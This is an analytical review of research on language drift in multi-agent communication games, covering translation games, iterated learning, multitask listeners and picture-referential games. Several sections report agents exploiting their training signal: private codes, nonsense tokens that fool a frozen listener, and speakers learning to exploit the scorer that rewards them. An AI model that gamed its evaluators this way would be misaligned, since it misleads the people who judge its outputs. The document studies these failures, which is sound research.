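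One of the French captions describes an old man in a black jacket looking at a table. The speaker trained only on the task wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" five more times. The speaker trained with a language model as well wrote "a old man in a jacket looking on the table", followed by stray quotation marks. The speaker trained with both a language model and pictures wrote "an old man in a black jacket looking on the table".

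The first message was garbled but kept the colour, and the listener's German translation mentioned a man in a black shirt. With the language model, the message became grammatical but lost the word "black", and the German translation then omitted it too.

The same thing happened on a larger scale. Lee and colleagues took sentences from IWSLT and checked, for each word in the human English, whether the speaker also used it.

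| Training | "to" | Full stop | Determiners | Nouns | Verbs | Adjectives | Adverbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | .22 | .36 | .57 | .38 | .17 | .32 | .26 |
| With language model | .55 | .84 | .72 | .39 | .18 | .21 | .25 |
| With language model and retrieval | .62 | .88 | .74 | .43 | .26 | .33 | .29 |

The language model brought back the small grammatical words but did almost nothing for nouns and verbs. Adjectives got worse, falling from .32 to .21, likely because they are optional and hard to predict. "A man in a jacket" is more probable than "a man in a black jacket", so leaving out the colour improves the language-model score. The retrieval reward favours including "black", because it helps to separate this photograph from those of other men in jackets.

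This is the best evidence in the experiment that pictures do something different from a language model, but with both terms, adjectives only returned to their level under the task reward alone. Verbs also gained, from .18 to .26, which is a bit odd because the scorer uses still photographs. The table omits the speaker's results from before the game, so we can't tell how many of the original words survived. It also counts only exact matches, so a good synonym counts as a miss.

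The sentences come from talks, not captions, so they contain many words that can't be checked against a photograph. The speaker with the retrieval reward still did better on them. Perhaps preserving words like "black" and "jacket" during the game keeps the whole network from changing as much. Lee and colleagues didn't investigate this.

Word frequencies also shifted. Trained on the task reward alone, the speaker used common words too rarely and had an unusually large vocabulary. But it repeated itself so much that only 65% of the tokens in its caption translations were distinct, compared with 91% in the human captions. Adding a language model raised the share to 78%, and adding pictures raised it to 84%. The language model also made the speaker overuse very common tokens, especially quotation marks, which are frequent in many text collections but rare in captions. Adding pictures brought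 the frequencies closest to those of the pretrained speaker, though the vocabulary was still about a tenth smaller than before the game.

"Punk" is the clearest example of a word changing its meaning. In the development data, the human English has "child" in 35 captions, and one speaker trained only on the task wrote "punk" for 15 of them. For a child sitting on a rock, it wrote "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", and the listener produced correct German. No training sentence links "punk" with children, so the speaker and listener must have developed this usage during the game. But it did not always work. For a toddler eating a snack at a table, the speaker wrote "a punk sits sitting sitting next next a airline", and the listener's German described the child reading a book.

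Lee and colleagues saw fewer such switches when they added a language model, and none when they added pictures as well. They found these cases by reading examples and didn't count every word that changed meaning. They also didn't report a word-level analysis for the speaker trained with pictures but no language model. That speaker would be the cleanest test of whether pictures alone preserve meaning, because its low BLEU score could be due to poor grammar even if it used nouns correctly.

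### Pictures or captions?

Training the language model on MS COCO captions instead of Wikipedia improved the English score more than adding pictures did. Without pictures, switching to captions raised the score by 3.4 points, to 25.05. Adding pictures to the Wikipedia model raised it by 2.0 points, to 23.65.

Lee and colleagues anticipated this objection. They trained what they describe as a much stronger language model on all three collections and found that pictures still raised the score from 23.60 to 24.75. But that model was weaker for this purpose, since it preserved English less well than either caption model. WikiText103 has about 103 million words and Flickr30k's captions have under 2 million, so the combined model was mostly a model of Wikipedia. In the MS COCO row, which is a harder test, pictures add 1.2 points, although a run-to-run difference of that size is not unusual.

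Some of the advantage of the caption models may come from BLEU. A speaker that learns to begin with "a man in a" will match more four-word sequences in the reference captions, whether or not it uses the right nouns. BLEU would then overrate the caption-trained language models and underrate the pictures. The word-by-word table could have settled this, but Lee and colleagues don't report which language model they used for it. The many quotation marks suggest it was the Wikipedia one. If so, the evidence that a language model fails to protect adjectives and verbs comes from the comparison that favours pictures most.

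The scorer's training data overlaps with the game data, although Lee and colleagues stress that the agents' pretraining data does not. The scorer was trained on Flickr30k, the source of every photograph in Multi30k. If it used the standard 29,000 training photographs, it must have been trained on at least 26,986 of the game's 29,000, or 93%. Multi30k's English sentences are also among Flickr30k's captions, so for most rounds of training, the scorer had probably learned from the exact English sentence that the speaker was meant to produce.

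In principle, the retrieval reward needs no captions for the game's pictures, which is its main advantage over supervised captioning. In this experiment, the scorer was almost certainly trained on such captions. This isn't cheating on the test, because the scorer isn't used after training, but it means the experiment isn't evidence that the reward works without them. A scorer trained only on other photographs would give noisier rewards, and nobody knows how much of the gain would remain.

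Lee and colleagues don't report removing the overlap, although this is possible. In *Good for Misconceived Reasons*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2021) removed everything from Flickr30k that also appeared in Multi30k before training a picture retriever on it for a different experiment. Their retriever ranked the right photograph first only 22.8% of the time.

The overlap probably didn't help by supplying memorised wording, because the Flickr30k language model was trained on the same sentences and did no better than the MS COCO one (24.85 against 25.05). Its training didn't include which sentence belonged to which photograph, however, and the scorer adds that information.

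A scorer trained on captions also scores the text itself to some extent, since a message that looks nothing like a caption is unlikely to match the right picture. That may be why pictures appeared to add more to the Wikipedia model than to the caption models, if the difference is real. But the gain of 1.1 points over the Flickr30k language model is harder to explain this way, because that model was already trained on the same captions.

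### Lessons from translators that ignore pictures

Research on translation with pictures gives another reason for caution, because several gains on the same photographs had little to do with what the photographs showed. Wu and colleagues built translators with a gate that controls how much picture information gets through. One of them improved English-to-German BLEU from 41.02 to 41.96, about the size of the gains in the translation game. Yet its average gate value was around 10⁻²¹, so the finished translator used effectively no picture information. They concluded that the pictures had acted as random noise during training, which can stop a network from memorising its data. *Impact of Visual Context on Noisy Multimodal NMT* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion from experiments with random images.

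The explanation seems to be that a complete sentence leaves little for a picture to add. *Probing the Need for Visual Context in Multimodal Machine Translation* (2019) reports that translation models use pictures when words are missing from the source text and are less sensitive to them when the sentence is complete. *Vision Matters When It Should* (2021) argues that models learn to use a picture only if it provides information beyond the text.

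Those translators receive the picture as an extra input, which they can ignore. In the translation game, the picture affects the reward, and the speaker can't prevent this. The French sentence already tells the speaker everything it needs to know about the scene. The picture serves to check the English, which it can do even when it adds no information about the scene.

Still, the same control experiment would have been valuable. Lee and colleagues could have paired each French sentence with a photograph from another sentence and trained again. If English still improved, the scorer would be helping by rewarding caption style or by adding noise. The gain would probably disappear, given what happened to the adjectives, but that is a guess.

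### A cheaper anchor that nobody tried

The most obvious missing baseline is a conditional prior. Lee and colleagues had one to hand, namely the speaker as it was before the game. A frozen copy could have scored every message given the French sentence, with a reward of

log p_L(g|m) + β log p₀(m|f)

where f is the French sentence and p₀ the frozen copy. This needs no photographs and no captions. It would penalise "punk" as a translation of "enfant" directly, because the pretrained translator gives that word a very low probability in that place. It would also cover words such as "because" or "yesterday" that a photograph can't check.

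Because the frozen translator was trained on talks, it would keep the speaker's English close to that of talks and preserve any mistakes it made on captions. Pictures provide a separate check on those mistakes. The two anchors may well work best together, but without the comparison the experiment can't show that pictures are worth collecting.

The evaluation also had no human readers. What matters is whether a person who never played the game would understand the speaker, and BLEU and word counts are only indirect measures of that. Here again there was an easy substitute, a copy of the listener from before the game. It knew ordinary English but none of the pair's habits, so its German translations of the final messages would have shown how much an outsider could recover.

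### From "required" to "best"

Lee and colleagues softened their claim before publication. A 2018 draft, titled *Countering Language Drift via Grounding*, argued that grounding is required because a language model doesn't fully solve the problem. In the abstract published in November 2019, they say that combining the two constraints "gives the best communication performance".

The milder wording fits the results better. A caption-trained language model recovered 86% of the lost English score without pictures. Seeded iterated learning, a method in which agents repeatedly learn from copies of themselves, later kept English BLEU from falling in the same game, also without pictures, though it did not make the messages better at retrieving the right photograph. The draft's argument holds in a narrower form. A model that never receives the input can't detect a consistent swap of two words, so something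 has to connect the message to its subject, which could be a picture or the French sentence.

Even the published claim depends largely on one row of the table. "Communication performance" means the German score. Adding pictures raised that score by a full point with the Wikipedia model, with very little variation between runs. With either caption model, the gain was only 0.2 points, which is within the noise.

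Attempts to reproduce the work have examined drift more than the use of grounding to prevent it. JACKHAHA363 (2019), in *Submission for #97*, reimplemented the draft's game for a reproducibility challenge and confirmed that the task reward alone causes drift. Tuning the learning rate and the exploration bonus gave somewhat better results than the draft's baseline, but worse than its results with grounding. One reviewer of the reproduction noted that adjusting the reward for message length was essential, which the draft didn't mention.

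In Lu and colleagues' rebuilt version, English started at 29.39 and fell by 6.0 points with the length cap, compared with 14.8 in the original. They trained the speaker by passing approximate gradients through the message instead of using REINFORCE, so the training method may have caused much of the original collapse. They used a picture scorer only to measure drift. Neither group trained a speaker with the retrieval reward, so the only direct evidence for it is the three original runs of each version.

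## Keeping English stable in the same game without pictures

The best argument that agents don't need pictures comes from the same translation game. In 2020, Lu and colleagues rebuilt the game and kept the speaker's English at its starting level with no photographs and no language model in the reward. In 2021, Jacob and colleagues showed that a listener with several tasks keeps its English better than a listener with one. If either method works well enough, a retrieval reward may be unnecessary.

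### Learning from a copy

Lu and colleagues call their method seeded iterated learning. It starts with the pretrained speaker and listener, the "students", and repeats a loop:

1. Copy both students. The copies are the teachers.
2. Train the teachers together on the game for 4,000 steps, with nothing to protect their English.
3. Have the teacher speaker translate French captions into English, always writing its most probable next word.
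4. Train the student speaker to reproduce those messages, but only for 200 steps.
5. Train the student listener on the game for 300 steps while the student speaker stays fixed.

The loop then repeats with new copies. The student speaker never trains on the task reward and learns only what it can from the teacher in 200 steps.

The idea comes from Simon Kirby's work on how languages change as each generation learns from the last. A learner hears a limited number of sentences, so patterns that cover many sentences survive and one-off oddities tend to get lost. Neural networks can memorise oddities, so Lu and colleagues limit the number of training steps instead of the number of sentences.

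Suppose that after some time in the game the teacher translates "enfant" as "child" 70% of the time and as "punk" 30% of the time. The teacher always writes its most probable word in step 3, so the student trains only on "child", and the new usage disappears. But if the game has already pushed "punk" to 55%, the student trains only on "punk", and imitation makes the drift worse. The teacher therefore can't train for too long between lessons, but if it trains too briefly, the frequent imitation disrupts what it is learning about the task.

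Two results support this account. In most rounds, a language model assigned higher probability to the student's English after imitation than to the teacher's English it had imitated. And when Lu and colleagues stopped the loop after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with ordinary training, the agents' English began to deteriorate sharply while the task score kept rising. The loop limits drift only while it runs, so it has to continue for as long as the agents play.

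A toy game gives more direct evidence about word meanings. Each object has five properties with five possible values, and each value has exactly one correct word, so Lu and colleagues could check every word. The agents started at about 65% correct. With ordinary training they ended up better at the task than at the language, so they must have communicated some objects successfully using the wrong words. Seeded iterated learning did clearly better on both measures. However, the toy language is perfectly regular, and a method that favours regular patterns should do well on it.

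In the toy game, longer imitation did no harm when the student copied the greedily chosen words from step 3. It damaged the language when the student instead copied the teacher's full probabilities, including the 30% for "punk" in the example above.

None of this guarantees that the agents stay with English. Sullivan and Koller's upper limit on drift under imitation assumes a fixed set of texts, but here each teacher writes a new set. Lu and colleagues cite older mathematical work in which ordinary iterated learning ends in a language that doesn't depend on the first one, so each of their students continues from the previous one instead of starting from scratch. Starting each student from the original pretrained speaker would be safer for English, but when they tried it, the task score soon stopped improving.

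### The translation scores

The table gives averages over five runs, measured when German scores peaked. The last two columns show the average surprisal of the English messages under a language model (lower means more fluent) and the percentage of messages from which a picture scorer identified the right photograph out of 20.

| Training | German BLEU | English BLEU | Surprise | Right photograph |
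|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 15.68 | 29.39 | 2.49 | 21.9 |
| Listener only, speaker frozen | 22.02 | 29.39 | 2.49 | 21.9 |
| Task only | 27.11 | 14.50 | 5.33 | 9.7 |
| Task only, with length cap | 26.94 | 23.41 | 5.04 | 18.9 |
| Task plus human examples, weight 0.1 | 27.43 | 19.16 | 4.05 | 13.6 |
| Task plus human examples, weight 1 | 27.35 | 29.73 | 2.59 | 23.7 |
| Task plus human examples, weight 5 | 24.64 | 30.84 | 2.51 | 23.5 |
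| Seeded iterated learning | 28.29 | 29.40 | 2.15 | 21.7 |

Lu and colleagues write that training on the task alone raised the German score by 11.32 points and lowered the English score by 10.2. Their table puts the English loss at 14.9 points, and they don't explain the difference. The loss is large either way, and seeded iterated learning avoided it while raising the German score by 12.6 points, more than any other method in the table.

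They also tried a reward from a language model trained on MS COCO captions, their closest equivalent to the language-model reward of Lee and colleagues. With the game and training method fixed, this reward beat task-only training on both scores but let English drift further than seeded iterated learning, which relies on copying. Adding a bonus for varied wording, which turns the reward into the KL penalty, made both scores worse than under task-only training.

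### Photographs as a measuring device

Lu and colleagues used their picture scorer only to measure drift, so the picture scores in the table did not influence the agents. With seeded iterated learning, the score barely changed, from 21.9% to 21.7%, while fluency improved by 11% according to the paper's text and by closer to 14% according to its table.

The flat score is partly encouraging, since task-only training more than halved it, but it started at only 21.9%. Guessing gives 5%, and the scorer that Faghri and colleagues tested did better than 21.9% with human captions even when choosing from 1,000 photographs. Lu and colleagues don't report how their scorer did with human captions, so we can't tell whether the speaker described scenes badly or the scorer was weak. A weak scorer would detect widespread damage but might miss a few words that had changed their meaning.

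The fluency gain is doubtful too. It was measured with a language model trained on MS COCO captions, so a speaker that picks up the style of captions gets a better score. In a small test, 22 people preferred the speaker from before the game to the one from seeded iterated learning in 59% of comparisons when they saw only the English, but preferred the later speaker in 60% when they also saw the French. Neither difference is statistically conclusive, but people did not clearly find the new English more fluent.

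Some individual messages were poor. For "a man cooking burgers on a black grill", the speaker wrote "a man doing the datadon a black barbecue". Lu and colleagues report that rare words still drifted and that some grammatical messages didn't match their captions. They suggest that a poor pretrained model and a lack of grounding may have caused these problems.

Their examples suggest that a picture scorer would help with only some of these errors. It has a fair chance of detecting that nobody is cooking burgers. It would probably miss the error in "a woman playing a piece on his violin", which the speaker wrote after the game, where it had written "her violin" before. The game also fixed some errors by itself. The pretrained speaker described some men on a bus as wearing black uniforms instead of blue, and all the speakers trained on the game got the colour right, presumably because the listener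 needed it to produce the German caption. In this game, the German caption already rewards much of the detail that a photograph would.

### Bringing human sentences back

The main alternative that needs no pictures is to replay human examples during the game, a family of methods that Lowe and colleagues named supervised self-play. In the translation game, the speaker keeps training on human translations of TED talks while it plays, and a weight α sets how much they count. The table shows a trade-off between English and German. At an α of 0.1, German does well but English falls by 10 points. At 5, English ends above its starting level, but German gains 3.6 points less than with seeded iterated learning.

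The middle setting, a weight of 1, deserves more credit than Lu and colleagues give it. The speaker's English was slightly better than with seeded iterated learning, and its German score was only 0.9 points lower. Its picture score of 23.7% was the best in the table and higher than before the game. So a loss based only on text about other subjects was associated with messages that fitted the photographs better.

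With supervised self-play, English eventually collapses. Seeded iterated learning avoids this collapse, but Lu and colleagues found a different weakness in a follow-up paper. They measured how much probability the trained speaker assigns to real human translations, and seeded iterated learning did much worse than supervised self-play. A language model assigns high probability to the speaker's own messages, but the speaker has become worse at predicting what a person would write, as one would expect when it sees no human sentences after pretraining.

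Their combined method, supervised seeded iterated learning (SSIL), trains the teacher on the game loss plus a supervised loss on human examples, while the student still only imitates the teacher. The two losses can conflict when training the teacher, but the student always has a single, consistent target. Lu and colleagues found that SSIL matched the other two methods on German, ended with the best English BLEU and didn't collapse. It predicted human translations better than seeded iterated learning did, though still not as well as supervised self-play. Mixing human sentences directly into the student's training data worked less well, and its results depended heavily on the proportions.

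SSIL is the strongest of these methods on text measures. But the follow-up paper dropped the picture test, so nobody knows whether SSIL's messages fit the photographs better than those of the earlier methods.

### One listener with several tasks

Jacob and colleagues protect English by making one listener serve several speakers, each with its own task. A private code that works for one speaker may not work for the others.

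In their button game, the first task is the familiar one, red for a triangle and blue for a square. The second task reverses the buttons, so an English-speaking speaker should now send "push blue" for a triangle. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the probabilities that the two speakers send "push red" for a triangle (and "push blue" for a square), and θ_L the probability that the listener presses the button that the message names. English corresponds to θ₁ = 1, θ₂ = 0 and θ_L = 1. Up to a constant factor, gradient ascent on the total reward changes the three numbers at these rates:

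- θ₁ at the rate θ_L − ½
- θ₂ at the rate ½ − θ_L
- θ_L at the rate θ₁ − θ₂

The pair that lost its English when it played alone had a listener at 0.7 and a speaker at 0.2. Suppose the listener now has two speakers, both starting at 0.2. At first θ₁ and θ₂ are equal, so the listener doesn't change. Because the listener is above one half, θ₁ rises and θ₂ falls. θ₁ − θ₂ is then positive, which moves the listener further towards English, and both speakers change faster as a result. All three end up using English. The speakers' starting value doesn't matter because a habit that is wrong for one task is right for the other, so its two effects on the listener cancel.

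The proof assumes a listener that starts above one half, speakers that start alike, and two tasks that are exact opposites. Having two tasks makes the swapped code harder to reach but doesn't lower its score, since a listener that reversed both messages could still win every round of both tasks once its speakers adapted. Seeded iterated learning has the same limitation, because a consistent swap of "red" and "blue" is as regular as English and the student would imitate it faithfully. A frozen picture scorer does lower the swapped code's score, even after the agents have settled on it.

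Jacob and colleagues then tested the idea in MiniRTS, a strategy game in which the speaker gives orders and the listener controls an army. The speaker chooses from 500 common human instructions, so grammar can't break down and any drift must be in meaning. Both agents first learned from 5,392 games in which pairs of humans played against a computer, then trained to win. In the multitask version, one listener trained on three sets of rules, with a separate speaker for each. The rules differed in how strong each kind of unit was against the others.

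To measure drift, they ordered the listener to build particular units and recorded what it built. They arranged the results in a grid of units named against units built, then added up the probabilities of all the wrong combinations. The sum was 2.98 after training on one set of rules and 1.98 after training on three. If the grid covers the six units that the paper names, the listener built the wrong unit about half the time after training on one set of rules, and still about a third of the time after training on three. The paper gives no figure for the listener before reinforcement learning, so some of the errors may be left over from imperfect imitation of people.

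Pairing each listener with an unfamiliar speaker, the original one trained only on human games, gives similar evidence. The single-task listener won 48.4% of these games and the multitask listener won 60.7%. Part of that gap is probably skill, because the multitask listener also won more with its own speaker, 76.5% against 65.7%. The comparison is cleaner after three times as much training, when the multitask listener led by 3.7 points with familiar speakers and by 8 points with the unfamiliar one. It therefore seems to have kept more of the shared meaning.

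In MiniRTS, the meaning of "swordman" shifted toward "spearman" because spearmen are slightly stronger under the original rules, and a listener that confuses the two in this way wins more often. Under one of the other sets of rules, swordmen can hurt dragons and spearmen can't, so the same misreading should lose games. Multitask training can correct a word's meaning only if misreading the word hurts the listener's results in some task. A scorer that had learned what swordmen look like could correct it without such a task.

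### The missing comparison

Seeded iterated learning looks slightly better than the retrieval reward in the comparison by Lu and colleagues, who list one result from Lee and colleagues beside their own. That result comes from a version with pictures, the one with the best German, and its English ended 2.4 points below where it started. The version with the best English ended only 0.9 points below its start, and a gap of that size between two separate experiments means little.

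The two teams also used different training methods and started from different scores, and these differences matter more than a point of BLEU. Under the same length cap, the speaker of Lee and colleagues lost more than twice as much English from task-only training as the other team's speaker did. The retrieval reward therefore had far more damage to prevent under that cap, although seeded iterated learning kept English stable without such a reward.

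Lu and colleagues could easily have added a direct test, since they had a trained picture scorer and the original code from Lee and colleagues. They wanted a method that needs no outside supervision, so none of their baselines rewards the speaker for retrieval, and the question remains open. A fair test would also need a second scorer for the evaluation, because a speaker can learn to exploit the scorer that rewards it.

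Nobody appears to have published such a test since. The latest theoretical work doesn't address the question, because Sullivan and Koller deliberately exclude models that take pictures as input. The two approaches could also work together. SSIL already adds a supervised loss to the teacher's training, and a retrieval reward could be added there too. It could discourage a word like "punk" while the teacher still used it only 30% of the time, before imitation made it permanent.

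## Private conventions between agents that look at the same pictures

In the translation game, only the scorer received the photographs. In practice, agents that look at the pictures themselves still drift readily. A shared picture determines what a message is about, but the agents can still choose which features of the picture each word stands for, and a listener that learns alongside the speaker can adapt to almost any choice.

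### Symbols that work on random noise

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, rebuilt the 2016 game of Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, in which both agents see the same two pictures and the speaker sends a single symbol. The agents start with no English, so the experiment shows what word meanings they learn from the game alone. Both receive each picture as features from a pretrained image classifier. These features are usually similar for two avocados and very different for an avocado and a telephone. Bouchacourt and Baroni expected the agents to preserve these similarities and differences, since they must tell two kinds of object apart in each round.

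To check, they measured how similar each network's representations were for every pair of test pictures, then correlated these similarities between networks. The agents learned to communicate in 96 of 100 runs. In those runs, the speaker's similarities correlated with the listener's at 0.98, but each agent's correlation with the original features was only 0.33. In the four runs that failed, the agents matched each other poorly (0.39) and stayed closer to the features. Learning to communicate had made the two networks' representations more like each other and less like the original features. In one speaker, the similarity between two avocado pictures fell from 0.82 to −0.27, while the similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

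On average, the agents' representations of pictures of the same kind of object moved apart. They should have moved closer together if the explanation were harmless and the agents had just stopped telling one dog from another, a distinction the game never requires.

Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the picture features with random numbers that depicted no objects. The agents still won 95% of rounds, compared with 50% by chance. When the experimenters swapped which of the two random inputs was the target, the speaker's most probable symbol changed in more than 99% of cases. A symbol in this code seems to work more like "the one with more of this" than like "avocado".

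The original 2016 study also had a harder version of the game, meant to encourage agents to use symbols for kinds of object. The speaker and listener saw different photographs of the same two kinds of thing, such as a beaver and a bayonet. Only 19 of 100 runs succeeded. The agents from the best run won 83% of rounds in their own game and 87% when the pictures were random noise.

The noise test shows that the agents can communicate without any objects, but not that they ignore objects when objects are present. Agents trained on identical pictures still won 72% of rounds when speaker and listener saw different photographs of the same things. The quirks of one photograph can't explain that, so the symbols must carry something that different pictures of a beaver have in common, though it could be as crude as being browner than the other picture.

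One remedy is to keep training the agents to recognise objects while they play the game. Ohmer, Marino and colleagues (2021) did this in *Mutual Influence Between Language and Perception in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, using 64 objects that differ in colour, size and shape. The agents continued to classify objects so that they would not lose visual distinctions the game didn't need. The partners' representations still aligned, and those representations became more accurate for the attributes that the messages distinguished. This training preserves the agents' ability to tell objects apart, but an agent that can tell cubes from cylinders can still swap the words for them.

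### Questions and answers about a picture

Agents that first learn from human dialogue also drift. Zhu, Zhang and Metaxas (2017), in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Object Grounding via Self-Talking*, used GuessWhat?!, a game about finding one object in a crowded picture. One network asks questions, a second answers "yes", "no" or "n/a", and a third, the guesser, uses their exchange to pick an object. After all three had learned from conversations between people, their success rate was 41.7%. Zhu and colleagues then trained them on the game and varied which of the three could keep learning.

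| Networks that kept learning | Success | Answers people agreed with | Average rank of questions (1 is best, 5 worst) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioner | 58.2% | – | 1.71 |
| Questioner and answerer | 65.1% | 80.1% | 1.97 |
| Questioner and guesser | 63.1% | – | 2.71 |
| All three | 82.9% | 59.0% | 4.98 |
| All three, with pruning | 81.3% | 68.1% | 3.53 |

When all three were learning, the agents came close to the human success rate of 84.4%, but people ranked their questions last almost every time. The questions had become strings such as "is it in front left front left front left?", and the answerer often said "n/a" when "yes" or "no" was clearly right. Its 59% agreement with people is poor, since a coin toss would agree with them about half the time on yes-or-no questions.

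The guesser is the listener here, and the second and fourth rows differ only in whether it could adapt. Letting it learn raised success by 18 points and lowered agreement with people by 21. Zhu and colleagues suspected that as the guesser adapted to the other agents' odd language, it rewarded them too generously. They tried pruning, which deletes a question before it reaches the guesser if it repeats a phrase or nearly duplicates an earlier question. This recovered less than half of the lost agreement. Pruning targets only repetitive questions, so it doesn't remove a false "yes" to a well-formed one.

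### How far people fall behind the trained listener

In 2020, Lazaridou and colleagues compared the trained listener directly with people. They used Abstract Scenes, 10,000 clip-art pictures in which two children, Mike and Jenny, camp, play and meet bears. Each picture has several human-written captions that describe different things in it. In each round, the listener chooses between the target picture and one distractor, which looks similar to the target in the difficult version of the game. In a small trial, a person picked the right picture 81% of the time when given a random true caption of the target, and 97% of the time when another person had chosen the most helpful caption.

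The next table shows success on the difficult pairs. Each speaker had its own listener, trained on its messages, and people then judged the same speaker's messages in 400 games.

| Speaker | Its own listener | People | Listener's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented code, no English | 98% | 50% | +48 |
| Captioner that never trained on the game | 77% | 78% | −1 |
| Captioner fine-tuned on the game | 82% | 62% | +20 |
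| The same, with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% | +10 |
| Captioning and game trained together | 94% | 71% | +23 |
| Random human caption | 74% | 81% | −7 |

People did best with the captioner that had never played and with the human captions. Every speaker whose wording changed during the game became easier for its partner to understand and harder for people to understand. With 400 games per speaker, a difference of about 6 points between two human scores is unlikely to be due to chance, so the falls from 78% are real, but the difference between 69% and 71% is too small to distinguish from chance.

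The KL penalty in this experiment keeps the speaker close to the pretrained captioner, so it provides the anchor missing from the translation experiments, a conditional prior. It raised the speaker's score with people by about 7 points, but people still understood the resulting speaker less well than the original captioner. Continued captioning also limited the damage, though the pair came to outscore people by 23 points. This suggests that captions anchor meanings during the game less firmly than Havrylov and Titov had hoped.

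The last row of the table shows that the trained listener interprets ordinary English less well than people do, so the lead should be slightly negative for a speaker with no private habits. A lead of zero could therefore include a few points of private meaning.

### Measuring whether a message fits its picture

Lazaridou and colleagues scored the messages with a language model, log p(m), and a pretrained captioner, log p(m|image), to find out what had gone wrong with them. One of their speakers used "tree" to mean the ground and wrote "the tent is in the tree", which is good English but should get a poor score from the captioner.

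The captioner also gives ungrammatical messages a low score, whatever the picture shows. Subtracting log p(m) from this score shows how much more likely the picture makes the message, which is a better guide to whether the words fit. The last column below shows the result for the published averages.

| Speaker | log p(m) | log p(m\|image) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioner that never trained on the game | −8.63 | −7.72 | 0.91 |
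| Fine-tuned on the game, with KL penalty | −11.75 | −10.78 | 0.97 |
| Captioning and game trained together | −18.08 | −19.67 | −1.59 |

With the KL penalty, log p(m|image) and log p(m) both dropped by about 3. The messages were odd English but fitted their pictures about as well as before, so the drop in log p(m|image) was not evidence of semantic drift. When captioning and the game were trained together, log p(m|image) fell below log p(m), meaning that messages such as "mike is jenny on the the tent" were less likely for their own pictures than for no picture in particular. These figures are rough because the language model and the captioner are separate networks. The speaker fine-tuned without a penalty produced messages like "camping camping camping", and both scores were so low that the difference between them has no useful meaning.

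Neither measure involves the distractor, so a fluent, true message can get a perfect score on both and still be useless for choosing between the two pictures.

### True captions with a private meaning

In the central experiment of the 2020 paper, the speaker no longer writes its own messages. It receives up to five captions that people wrote for the target picture and learns only which one to send, so every message is fluent English and true of its picture. Lazaridou and colleagues trained the speaker with a listener that was also learning, and allowed more and more of the two networks to change.

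| What could change, besides the listener's reading of messages | Trained listener | People | Listener's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's choice of caption | 88% | 92% | −4 |
| Choice of caption and speaker's image network | 92% | 90% | +2 |
| Choice of caption and both image networks | 96% | 88% | +8 |

In one test round, the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", but Mike had a hat in both pictures, so a person could only guess which one was meant. The listener picked the target, so the caption must have carried information beyond its English meaning. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the agents may have come to use the sentence for a yellow hat, or for a picture with darker pixels.

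The agents can develop a private code even when every message must be true, because a speaker with five true captions still has to choose one, and the choice itself carries information. Suppose the speaker mentions the hat when the target is the darker picture and the bear when it is the lighter one. Each caption is true whenever the speaker uses it, but a listener that has learned the pattern can pick the target without looking for a hat or a bear. Telling two pictures apart takes one bit, and a free choice among five captions can carry up to 2.3 bits, which is more than enough for such a code.

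The listener's lead over people grew by 12 points, 8 from the listener getting better and 4 from people doing worse. If each human score rests on 400 games, as in the main experiment, the fall from 92% to 88% is of borderline statistical significance. Some of the listener's improvement could also be ordinary learning, because its image network was changing and may have become better at spotting hats. Testing the trained listener on captions chosen by a person would have separated better image recognition from private meaning, but the paper doesn't report such a test. "Mike has a hat" is good evidence that private meanings existed, but much weaker evidence of how common they were.

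The harm was also modest. Even in the last row, people did better than the 81% they scored with a random true caption, whereas with the invented code they were at chance. The speaker had learned to choose captions that help anyone, along with some habits that helped only its partner.

### A listener that does not learn

If the problem is that the listener adapts, freezing it is a simple fix. Lazaridou and colleagues pretrained a listener to play the game using human captions, chosen by a simple rule to share few words with the distractor's captions. They then kept the listener as a fixed scorer while the speaker learned from its choices.

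The results with people were mixed. Human success with the KL-penalty speaker rose from 69% with a learning listener to 75% with a frozen one, but success with the speaker that combined captioning and the game fell from 71% to 68%. Neither change is conclusive on its own, and neither speaker reached 78%, the human success rate with the captioner that had never played the game. People did better with a speaker that could only pick from a frozen captioner's sentences, succeeding 86% of the time.

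A frozen listener can be a good stand-in for people until a speaker trains against it. Lazaridou and colleagues first used their frozen listener only to test speakers that had trained with other listeners. With the speaker that combined captioning and the game, the frozen listener and people both scored 71%. When they trained the same kind of speaker with the frozen listener's choices as the reward, the listener's score rose to 80% and people's fell to 68%.

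Wang, White and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*, report an extreme case of a private convention. Their game uses three pictures of simple coloured shapes. They trained a listener on correct descriptions, froze it, and then trained a speaker with it. When the speaker could use only the 15 tokens that occur in those descriptions, it won 90% of new games with that listener and 80% with a different one. When it could choose from the 51,000 tokens of GPT-2, an early language model, it won 94% with its own listener but 36% with a different one, which is about chance. Only 1% of the speaker's tokens then had anything to do with the game's shapes and colours.

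Freezing failed here because the listener had not been trained on most of those tokens but still made confident predictions from them. Training rewarded the speaker for nonsense that happened to make this particular network favour the right picture. Wang and colleagues reduced the problem by averaging the predictions of 30 separately trained listeners. All of them respond correctly to "red circle", but if three listeners receive the same nonsense and each confidently predicts a different picture, the average gives every picture a probability of about one third, and the speaker isn't rewarded for the nonsense. Averaging closed most of the gap with unfamiliar listeners and raised the share of relevant tokens to 48%. About half of the tokens were still unrelated to the game, and no people took part, so the speaker's English was probably worse than its scores suggest.

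Testing a speaker with a different neural listener is a useful check, but it can overstate how well people will understand the speaker. In *ShapeGlot* (2019), a speaker that used an internal listener to choose its descriptions of object shapes scored 92.2% with another network trained on different data, and 78.7% with people. Some of that gap may come from the similar design of the two networks. People still did 10.4 points better with this speaker than with one that described the target without considering a listener, so most of what it had learned also worked with people.

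Frozen listeners have worked better with newer models. Wright and Suhr (2026), in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, trained Molmo, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, to describe an object so that a listener could point to it in the picture. The listener was a frozen copy of Molmo, and the speaker was rewarded when the listener pointed to the right place. A KL penalty kept the speaker close to its starting point. The share of objects that people could find from the speaker's descriptions rose from 75.2% to 86.0%, but the descriptions averaged 18 words. Human descriptions averaged 3.4 words, and people could find 92.5% of the objects from them.

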